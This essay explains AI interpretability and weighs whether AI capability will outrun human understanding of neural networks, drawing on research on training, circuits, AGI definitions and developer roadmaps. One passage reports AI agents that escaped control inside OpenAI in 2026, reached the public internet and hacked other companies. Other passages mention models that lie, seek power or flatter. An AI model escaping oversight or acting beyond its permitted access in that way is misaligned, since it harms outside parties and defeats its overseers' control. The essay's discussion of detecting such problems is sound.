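# Will AI Surpass Humans Before We Understand How It Works?

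## What the question asks

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are artificial neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. How it does this depends on numbers called parameters, and there can be billions of them. People choose the general form of the function, but a computer finds the parameters through an automatic procedure called training. This is why engineers can build a system that writes poems or proves theorems without knowing how it does either. The systems keep getting more capable, while a smaller research effort than the one improving them is trying to work out what goes on inside. The question is whether AI will surpass people in most kinds of thinking before anyone has a good understanding of how it works.

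### How training produces a network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a deep learning system. The architecture is the general form of the function, a long chain of simple operations. The data are the examples the system learns from. The task is a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. The learning rule specifies how to change the parameters.

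Training begins with random parameters, so the first outputs are nonsense. The computer runs some examples through the network, measures the loss, and uses calculus to work out, for each parameter, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss. Then it nudges all the parameters at once in the direction that lowers it. In symbols:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the gradient (the list of slopes) and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step. Take a toy network with a single parameter, currently 3, and a loss of (θ − 1)². The slope is 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves the parameter to 2.6, and the loss drops from 4 to 2.56. After enough steps, the parameter settles close to 1. Training a large model repeats the same step with billions of parameters, and nobody can say beforehand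 what values they will end up with. Engineers then turn the model into a chatbot, largely by training it further on examples of how a chatbot should answer.

So engineers write the learning procedure. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers understand those lines and teach them to students. Training then produces millions of numbers. Lillicrap and Kording could inspect any of them, but they knew nobody who could say how such a network tells a cat from a dog. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

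*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, contrasts modern AI with older software such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's builders had put every number in the program for a reason, so they could have fully explained what each one meant and predicted, with some confidence, what changing it would do.

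Anyone with access to a neural network's files can record every parameter and every intermediate value, so the common label "black box" is slightly misleading. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of understanding a network to its complexity rather than to anything hidden, because what the numbers do together is too complicated to work out just by looking at them.

### Inside a trained network

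Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Each unit in the network, called a *neuron*, computes one number from its inputs, called its *activation*. Activations change with every input, unlike parameters, which stay fixed after training.

An example from computer code shows the parts working together. In the programming language Python, a piece of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind, so a model that predicts code has to keep track of which kind came first. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained models on Python and isolated the components that do this. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) documents that one neuron there becomes active on double quotes and another on single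 quotes. An attention mechanism, which moves information from one position in the text to another, then copies the type of the opening mark to later positions, and the model predicts the matching mark.

"Double-quoted text" is a *feature*, a pattern of activations that stands for a concept and affects what the model does. In this case the pattern is just one neuron. The whole chain, from the neurons that detect the quotation mark to the prediction, is a *circuit*, a group of connected units or features that together carry out a step of computation.

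The example is unusually clean because Gao and colleagues forced most of the parameters to zero to make circuits easier to isolate. In ordinary models, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*: the network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in several. This is possible because a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are almost at right angles, and features that lie along them interfere with each other only a little.

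Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons came to respond to several concepts even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own. Newer evidence also suggests that single neurons are more useful than the theory would suggest. Because neurons can respond to several concepts, many researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that one large class of neurons gives descriptions just as compact as those features do. Researchers still disagree about the right unit for describing a network.

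### What would count as surpassing humans

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, asks two questions about any claim that AI has surpassed humans: on what tasks, and compared to which humans?

The lowest standard in common use is the typical adult. Genewein and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the breadth and proficiency of a "well-educated adult".

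A professional standard is much harder to meet. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks systems against the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults, counting only those who have the skill in question. Most adults cannot translate Finnish contracts at all, so it is easy to beat the median adult at it and much harder to beat the median Finnish translator.

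The next level up is a system that outperforms every human, which is the top level for Morris and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for "superintelligence". Their system would have to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do so in virtually all domains.

A system can meet the first of these standards and fall far short of the last, so "surpass humans" means little unless the standard is specified. The professional standard is the most useful default here because the question is partly about whether people can still check what AI does, and professionals do most of that checking.

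The meaning of "most" depends on which cognitive axes are counted, and there is no agreed list. A cognitive axis is one kind of mental ability on which people and AI can be compared, such as mathematics or long-range planning. Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues each list ten, but the lists differ. Unlike the Burnell list, the Hendrycks list has a separate axis for mathematics but none for social cognition or metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking).

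Such choices can change the verdict. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of their ten abilities equal weight and scored GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 57% of the way to a well-educated adult. It earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but 4, 0 and 4 out of 10 on the three axes that concern memory. If those three were averaged into one axis and the resulting eight were weighted equally, the same results would give a total of about 65%. GPT-5 would then have at least half marks on a majority of the axes, five out of eight instead of five out of ten. GPT-5 is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model with uneven abilities.

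The choice of axes would hardly matter if all abilities rose together, as they nearly did for a while. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied a method from human intelligence testing to the scores of AI models to measure how much of the variation a single general factor could explain. On four standard tests, that factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models specifically for step-by-step reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is suggestive at best. If it is real, disputes about what counts as "most" will matter more than before.

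The frameworks of Burnell and colleagues and of Morris and colleagues are designed to measure what a system accomplishes, not how it does so. A model could therefore pass every test in them without anyone understanding how it works, so the second half of the question needs a separate measure.

### Four things people mean by "understood"

Arguments about whether anyone understands AI often go wrong because the two sides have different things in mind.

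Some people take understanding to mean a **theory of learning**, a set of general laws for how training, data and size shape a network. Simon and colleagues think such a theory is emerging, and compare it to physics and the study of trained models to biology. Engineers can already use it to find a good learning rate on a small model and apply that rate to a much larger one, which saves a lot of expensive trial and error. But the theory aims to describe averages and broad patterns, so even a complete version might not explain why a particular chatbot gave a particular answer.

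**Complete understanding** of one model is far more demanding. It would be an account of the model's internal computations detailed enough to explain and predict nearly all of its behaviour, close to what the makers of Deep Blue had. Researchers already have all the numbers in a model, but those are not enough. Lillicrap and Kording argue that, so far at least, understanding has required a compact description, and that one may not exist. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, but Go takes so many that nobody knows the number, and any short list leaves out much that would still improve play. A network that holds information about thousands of kinds of objects, and the peculiarities of each, may be more like Go. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that someone may yet find a suitable intermediate language, or that future AI may understand networks that people cannot.

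**Diagnostic understanding** requires less: enough insight into a model's internals to detect most serious problems reliably, without a full account of how it works. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a small-scale example from the research lab Transluce. Language models at the time tended to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce's researchers had collected statistics on which kinds of text most strongly activated each position inside a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model the question, some of the strongest activations were associated with dates, the 9/11 attacks and Bible verses. Among dates and verses, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. They had traced a fault to its cause while most of the model remained unexplained,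 but it was a single fault that everyone already knew about. Reliably detecting serious problems that nobody has spotted is much harder.

The last kind of understanding comes from **a model's own stated reasons**. A chatbot will readily explain any answer it gives, but the explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, cites research that traced how language models add. The models appear to represent numbers as positions on a circle or helix and to add by rotating. When asked how it got the sum, the model instead described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Stated reasons may often be accurate, but checking them against the internals takes one of the other kinds of understanding.

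Barez and colleagues define the *interpretability gap* as the disparity between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. What models do includes both capabilities and behaviours, while how they do it refers to internal mechanisms. On this definition, neither a theory of learning nor a fluent explanation from the model closes the gap by itself. The gap narrows with diagnostic understanding and would close with complete understanding. Barez and colleagues warn that it may widen as models grow. This can happen even while understanding improves, if ability improves faster.

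There are broadly three views on this question. One is that superhuman ability will come first, because training produces ability without any insight into how it works. *If Anyone Builds It* doubts that interpretability will ever catch up at its current pace. Another is that understanding can arrive in time, with AI doing much of the research. The third is that complete understanding is the wrong goal, and that understanding enough to diagnose problems would suffice. The disagreement is about how fast ability and understanding are growing, whether large networks have explanations short enough for people to grasp, whether people can trust AI to explain AI, and how much understanding safe oversight requires.

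## The case that superhuman ability comes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are the best-known defenders of the view that ability will come first. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and they wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its companion website. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

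1. Training selects for performance and not for legibility, meaning how easily people can understand a network's insides.
2. To make a model stronger, developers need more computing power, more data, and trial and error. They do not need an account of how the model works inside.
3. Far more people and money go into making models stronger than into understanding them.
4. Each new generation of models is a large jump in complexity, so researchers have to study it again.
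5. AI progress does not stop at the human level.

The conclusion is that AI will surpass people in most kinds of thinking before anyone understands how it works.

The argument depends on the claim that progress will not stop at the human level. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) defend this claim in *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk on MIRI's website, partly with the example of the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This suggests that there is nothing special about the human level. But every game of Go has a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as often as its developers like. Progress may be slower in cognitive skills where success is harder to judge and practice is more limited.

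Only some of the premises support the claim that ability comes first. If developers don't need to know how a model works internally, ability can advance without that understanding, and if ability keeps improving beyond the human level, it will eventually surpass people. The premises about legibility and about having to study each new model afresh show only that understanding will be late. Both could be true even if ability stopped improving next year, and researchers might then have decades to understand models that never surpass humans. The imbalance of people and money speeds up ability and leaves little for understanding, but funders could change it.

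### From Turing's pupil to Deep Blue

The idea that people might build thinking machines without understanding them is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked how to program a machine to pass as human in a written conversation. He guessed that the program would need at most about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, so at his pace the job would take sixty people fifty years, provided they discarded nothing. Turing wanted a quicker method, so he proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments.

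With this shortcut, Turing wrote, the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Earlier in the paper, he had allowed for machines that work even though their builders cannot satisfactorily describe how.

Turing did not say that machines would surpass people before people understood them, and two of his remarks count against that claim. He thought a machine's teacher might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also expected understanding to speed up the work, because an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it. His paper therefore supports the claim that developers can build a capable machine without understanding its inner workings,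 but not the stronger claim that such understanding would be useless to them.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control and communication in machines and living things, came closer to the full argument. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) discussed programs that played checkers by giving numerical weights to factors such as the pieces' value and mobility. A learning program stopped from time to time to work out which weights best matched the games that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

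Wiener accepted that people might be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later". He worried that they might understand it only after it had finished its task, when criticism would no longer help. He wrote that, to prevent disasters, understanding should develop in step with performance.

Wiener's concern was very close to the modern worry, though much of it was about speed. The checkers program was also much easier to understand than a modern network. People had chosen its factors, so anyone could look up how much weight it gave to mobility. A modern network learns its own factors, which are spread over billions of parameters that nobody has labelled.

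The builders of the chess program Deep Blue could explain every number in it, and Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show that AI developers have since lost this understanding. On If Anyone Builds It, they compare current knowledge of AI to that of a biochemist who has linked a protein to Parkinson's disease and suspects it plays a part, but cannot say everything the protein does. They admire Transluce's fix for a model that treated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9, but point out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

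The contrast between hand-built programs and trained networks explains why training a network doesn't by itself tell people how it works. It also shows that a system can be both superhuman and fully understood, since Deep Blue beat the world chess champion and its makers could explain all of it. But nobody managed to build by hand a program that could talk to people like a person. The case that superhuman ability comes first therefore depends on learned systems continuing to succeed where hand-built ones failed.

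Some evidence also suggests that training a network for performance does not select for or against legibility. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata revisited InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. When Cammarata and others first studied it, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Engineers have since changed how they build such networks, to help the deeper layers learn better and not to make them legible. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with these changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This is one image model, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

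### When people expected understanding to come first

For much of the history of AI, many researchers assumed that they would have to understand thinking before they could build a machine that thinks. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the 1955 proposal that launched the field, which was based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could, in principle, be described precisely enough to build a machine that simulates it.

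Fifty years after the workshop that followed, a conference at Dartmouth College still treated the matter in much the same way. The organisers asked participants when people would understand the basic operations of the human brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results. Of the 89 people who answered:

| Earliest date for sufficient understanding | Answers | Share |
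|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 6% |
| Within 10 years | 11 | 12% |
| Within 25 years | 9 | 10% |
| Within 50 years | 19 | 21% |
| Within 100 years or more | 26 | 29% |
| Never | 19 | 21% |

The organisers also asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Only 23 of 123 people (19%) thought this could happen within 50 years, while 44 of 89 (49%) thought people could understand the brain's basic operations well enough by then. As a group, the participants expected understanding to come before ability. The comparison is rough, because different numbers of people answered and "every other aspect" of intelligence is a very demanding standard.

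A milder form of the assumption was still around in 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents, who could pick several, chose cognitive science most often (48%), followed by artificial neural networks (40%), faster hardware (37%) and large datasets (36%). Companies went on to build today's AI mostly with the last three.

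So people built machines that converse and write software without first understanding the brain. This is good evidence that ability does not require that kind of understanding, but the conference question was about brains, and understanding an artificial network is a different matter. Current practice is better evidence about artificial networks. Simon and colleagues, who are optimistic about a theory of learning, concede that developers still train networks with methods found largely through trial and error, and that theory plays little part in developers' daily work. The exceptions include scaling laws, formulas that predict how performance improves with size and data and so help developers divide up a computing budget. Developers can use these formulas to decide how large a model to train without knowing what the finished model's neurons do.

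### People and money

On *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as all the work on making AI more capable. They call both figures guesses and give no data for them. Even if both were too low by a factor of ten, capability work would still have had about 100 times as many people and 1,000 times as much funding.

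The imbalance's effect on the relative speed of the two efforts is harder to estimate. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and that money does not buy the same thing as money spent on researchers' salaries, so the ratio of people is probably a better guide to research effort than the ratio of spending. But a field with a thousand times as many people does not move a thousand times as fast, especially when many of them are working on the same problems. The guesses are also nearly two years old, and companies such as Goodfire, where Cammarata works, now specialise in interpretability.

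Yudkowsky and Soares do not treat the imbalance as inevitable. About a decade earlier, they had told a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to do so. The foundation did not, and they would still give the same advice. But they doubt that money is the whole problem. They argue that biologists know more about living things than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists cannot observe the position of every atom and interpretability researchers can read every number in a model. Part of the difference is that biology is far older and has had far more funding. Yudkowsky and Soares think the rest is a sign that neural networks are hard to understand. If they are right, equal funding would narrow the gap but might not close it.

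### Steam engines and aircraft

Engineers have built useful machines before there was a theory to explain them. Simon and colleagues give two examples. Steam engines came before thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, and helped motivate it. Inventors developed aircraft through trial and error and by borrowing ideas from nature, and their work helped motivate aerodynamic theory.

A technology can outperform people long before a theory explains it. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the work that founded thermodynamics until 1824. For more than a century, engines outworked people and horses while nobody had a general theory of how much work heat could do. But theory sometimes comes first, as it did with nuclear fission, which physicists understood before anyone built a reactor.

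The steam engine is an imperfect precedent for AI because its builders lacked a different kind of understanding. They knew what the boiler, the piston and each valve were for, since they had put them there, but they lacked a general theory. AI developers have a few general laws about training, but they can't say what most of the parts of a finished model do. The history of steam shows that a theory of learning could arrive late without delaying engineers, but it isn't an example of engineers building a machine whose parts they couldn't explain.

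In both of Simon and colleagues' cases, theory eventually followed. Aerodynamics led to better aircraft and explained how birds fly, while thermodynamics explained much more than the efficiency of engines. Simon and colleagues take this as a reason to expect a theory of deep learning. That theory could still arrive after AI has surpassed people, so their optimism is compatible with ability coming first. The two cases are, however, evidence against the view that understanding will never come.

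People could also tolerate the wait for thermodynamics. A badly understood engine wasted coal and sometimes exploded, but it did not go anywhere or do anything its operators had not set it up to do. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, are different. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the public internet and by July were hacking other companies. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, but the public did not learn until August that the incident had been much worse than the first announcements implied.

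Wiener feared that people would work out what a machine had done only after it had done it, as happened here. The incident was partly a failure to watch the agents, and better monitoring might have caught the problem without any knowledge of their internals. It is therefore better evidence of the harm that late understanding can cause than of how late that understanding will come.

### Whether researchers have to study each model again

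Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that interpretability will ever catch up at its current pace, because each generation of models is usually much more complex than the last. How much this matters depends on how much of what researchers learn about one model applies to the next. They would have to start over with every release if none of it did, but if nearly all of it does, their knowledge accumulates and larger models become easier to study.

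Barez and colleagues distinguish two ways in which models might resemble one another. *Weak universality* means that different models learn similar algorithms, even if they encode them differently. For instance, two models might both complete Python strings by detecting the opening quotation mark and copying its type, but with different patterns of activation. *Strong universality* means that the models' internal representations also converge on a shared form. Researchers keep finding similar attention patterns, features and circuits in models of different kinds and sizes, which is decent evidence for the weak version. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from numerical measures of similarity, and recent studies have found those results to be fragile.

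Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may not generalise to others. Researchers would know what sort of mechanism to look for in the next model, but they would still have to find it.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested a direct way to carry findings over. They looked for a simple mapping from the activations of one language model to those of another. If *x* is the list of activations in a small model and *y* the corresponding list in a larger one, the mapping has the form

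y ≈ Ax + b

where A is a table of numbers and b is a fixed list of numbers. Once researchers have A, they can translate a feature. A feature that lies along the direction *d* in the small model should lie along A*d* in the large one.

Chen and colleagues used such mappings to move whole sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. Starting from a transferred autoencoder could halve the cost of training one for the larger model. Probes and steering vectors also worked well after transfer. Probes read a property off a model's activations, and researchers add steering vectors to the activations to change the model's behavior. However, features related to meaning transferred noticeably differently from features related to the structure of text.

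The small model's size also limits what can be translated. If it has 1,000 activations at the relevant point and the large model has 4,000, the translated directions can span at most 1,000 of the 4,000 dimensions. More importantly, a mapping can only translate what the small model contains, so it can't translate anything entirely new that the large model has learned.

Researchers may not always need to translate features to learn something about a larger model. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that smaller language models could use features from sparse autoencoders to predict the actions of larger ones. Such predictions could be useful for oversight, but even accurate ones can leave the larger model's mechanism unexplained.

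Changing a model can make earlier findings about it out of date. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) followed features in small language models through two common procedures. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and merging combines the parameters of two models. Both diluted the features, although one method of merging maintained those of the parent models. The features matched less well than one would expect from two similar models trained separately on the same data with the same settings. If the same is true of large models, researchers may have to recheck their findings after every substantial update, and companies update their models often.

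Cammarata's essay contains the most hopeful evidence. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly understandable. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds. On this account, researchers who study a small model learn a coarse version of what they will find in a bigger one. Cammarata reports similar results for the neurons of language models with up to trillions of parameters. If these results are correct, a larger model has more neurons to study, but each one is not much harder to understand.

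According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as essentially a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, explaining how a model reaches an answer requires knowing both what each neuron responds to and how neurons combine into circuits. A larger model has many more possible combinations.

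So the premise is too strong if it means that researchers start over with each model. They keep their methods, can often reuse tools, and know many of the features to expect. They still have to check that old findings apply and do new work wherever a model has learned to do something new. That new work matters most for the case that ability comes first, because a model that surpasses people at some kind of thinking may do so using mechanisms that no earlier model had.

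## The case that understanding can arrive in time

People who expect understanding to arrive in time mostly accept that developers can build capable models without knowing how they work, and that AI's abilities are ahead of our understanding for now. They think researchers can still catch up, partly because researchers can observe everything inside a network and partly because safety may require much less than complete understanding.

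### Amodei's bet

The best-known statement of this view is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and thought interpretability had a real chance of winning.

Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very likely find a wide range of problems in a model, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal, which was for interpretability to reach the point where it "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

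Both targets are for diagnostic understanding, which is far easier to reach than complete understanding. Anthropic's goal covers only "most" problems, so some serious ones could go undetected even if the company met it.

Amodei's confidence came from the pace of recent work. Anthropic had used sparse autoencoders to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Its researchers had also begun to trace circuits. When they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, and the "Texas" and "capital" features together activated one for Austin. Amodei wrote that nobody could have done either of these things a year earlier.

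By his own estimates, much work remained. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. He also expected a model to have millions of circuits, but researchers had found only a small number, by hand.

The dates are a bigger problem for the optimistic case. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) still thought in January 2026 that such AI could be as little as one to two years away, though he allowed that it might take considerably longer. If it arrives on the early schedule and the MRI arrives when he bet it would, ability will come first by at least two years. Understanding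 would come first only if Anthropic met its 2027 goal or ability took longer than Amodei feared.

### What became of the 2027 goal

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on 19 October 2026, does not include the 2027 goal. Anthropic says its interpretability team has a similar aim, to explain models' behaviour and find problems that are hard to see from outside, but gives no date. The company may still hold the goal internally, because the roadmap is a public list of only some of its highest-priority safety goals.

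The roadmap did include a more modest interpretability goal. In May 2026, Anthropic planned to use interpretability findings in its alignment assessments, which examine whether Claude behaves in line with the company's principles. It also planned to test its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned. The deadline was 1 October. In its October update, Anthropic reported that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about its models, included interpretability evidence. It had also run tests with deliberately flawed models, but less extensively than planned. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective.

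Interpretability has therefore become a routine part of how at least one leading company checks its models. This is real progress, but it doesn't show that the methods are reliable. To know that a method detects most problems, researchers need to know how many it misses, and the most direct way to find out is to plant problems in a model and count how many the method finds. Anthropic did less of this testing than it had planned.

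Meanwhile, AI has kept getting more capable. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, including those working on AI.

Amodei, a well-known optimist about interpretability, no longer thinks that faster safety research is enough by itself. In 2025, he wrote that people could steer AI progress but not stop it, and he mainly wanted to speed up interpretability. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its successors. He warned that this, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He now wants developers to slow down as well.

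### Full access to the network

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho argues that models should be easier to understand than organisms, a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on a timeline. Biologists have learned a great deal about living things from imperfect and often indirect measurements. Interpretability researchers can read every parameter and activation in a model, change any of them, and rerun experiments as often as their computing budget allows.

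Yudkowsky and Soares take the same comparison as a sign that networks are hard to understand. The right conclusion depends on how hard people have tried. Ho guessed in 2025 that the world had fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, and the field was only a few years old. Slow progress by so few people is weak evidence that the problem is intractable. Ho has a commercial interest in optimism, since Goodfire sells interpretability, but he concedes that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will eventually be able to explain.

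Researchers also have full access to training, since a computer can record every gradient and loss value. Simon and colleagues see complexity as the obstacle here too, because billions of parameters affect one another as they change, in ways that also depend on the data. To solve that problem, researchers need a simpler description of what they have already measured, rather than more measurements. Simon and colleagues believe they have begun to find such a description.

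### A mechanics of learning

They call this description *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branch of physics that explains how forces move objects. In training, gradients act like forces that move the network's parameters. Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

One is that theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. In a *deep linear network*, every layer only multiplies and adds. A single layer could compute anything that the whole stack can, but the stack learns differently. The smallest example has two parameters, *u* and *v*, and turns an input *x* into the output *uvx*. Suppose the correct output is *sx*, where *s* is the strength of a pattern in the data. Let *a* be the product *uv*, and let the loss be ½(s − a)². If *u* and *v* start out equal and the training steps are tiny, *a* changes over time at the rate

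da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The term (s − a) is the remaining error. The extra *a* is there because the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, so learning is slow while both are small. The equation has an exact solution:

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where a₀ is the starting value. Now suppose a network has to learn two separate patterns, with strengths 4 and 1, and that *a* starts at 0.01 for each:

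| Time | Strong pattern (target 4) | Weak pattern (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.80 |

By time 1.5, the network has learned almost all of the strong pattern but only 17% of the weak one. A network with a single layer would have approached both targets at the same relative speed. The stages therefore result from depth, and the equation predicts when each one will come. Simon and colleagues report that ordinary networks, which are not linear, also often learn simple functions before complicated ones.

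Theorists can also simplify a network by imagining that it is infinitely large, just as the ideal gas law assumes an infinite number of particles but describes real gases well. This approach revealed that networks can train in two very different ways. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, it learned features. Its parameters grew a lot and clustered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but through many tiny parameter changes that barely altered the network's internal representations.

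A different kind of evidence comes from simple laws that researchers discovered by measuring networks. The best known are the scaling laws, under which a model's loss on new data falls as a power of its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. For computing power *C*, the law has the form

L = kC^(−α)

Suppose *k* is 4 and *α* is 0.05. Training runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power give losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18. Each tenfold increase cuts the loss by about 11%, so a developer who has done only these three runs can predict that a run with 100,000 units will reach a loss of 2.25. Real laws are useful because they allow the same kind of prediction. But theorists don't know why the loss follows a power law, and they can't yet reliably work out *α* without measuring it.

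The settings that engineers choose before training also follow rules. For example, engineers can often double both the learning rate and the number of examples per step, halve the number of steps, and get nearly the same course of training. Finally, Simon and colleagues point to behaviour that very different networks share. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. When they do, the explanation probably lies in what the generators have in common, such as their data, rather than in the details of each design.

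The scaling laws and the rules about settings hold for large, realistic models, but they describe only a few overall quantities. The solvable networks explain more, but they are much simpler than a chatbot. Real networks are nonlinear in both their data and their parameters, and theorists have solved some special cases of such networks but have no general framework for them.

Many researchers doubt that a theory is possible, partly because people have looked for one for decades. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, so theorists have only lately had so much to explain and such quick ways to test their explanations. The field is also much bigger than it was, and major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. Another objection is that the systems theorists understand are primitive compared with a large language model. Simon and colleagues agree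 that explaining such models will take considerable time, but point out that theories of small parts of the process are already useful. Others object that the real need is for a theory of data. Simon and colleagues answer that we need both a theory of the structure in the data and a theory of how a network learns it.

These are good answers to the claim that no theory is possible, but they don't show that one will arrive soon. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, including how to predict *α*, and expect a theory of learning to be able to solve them within the next decade. That decade ends around 2036, about when Amodei's bet ends, and the theory would still not be one of a whole language model.

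### What a theory of learning leaves out

Even a finished theory would not explain what a particular trained model is computing. For example, the equation for the deep linear network predicts that the network will learn the pattern of strength 4 before the pattern of strength 1, whether the stronger pattern is a rule of grammar or a habit of flattering the user. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They also don't want it to describe everything, because a theory as detailed as the network would be no easier to understand than the network.

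A more serious objection for safety is that the theory mostly aims to predict averages. Suppose a model behaves well except on one input in a million, where it does something disastrous. Even if the loss on that input rises by 10, the average loss over the million inputs rises by only 0.00001. No developer would notice that on a scaling curve. Simon and colleagues deliberately favour accurate predictions of typical behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. That is a sensible way to build a science, but it leaves rare disasters for people who study individual models to investigate.

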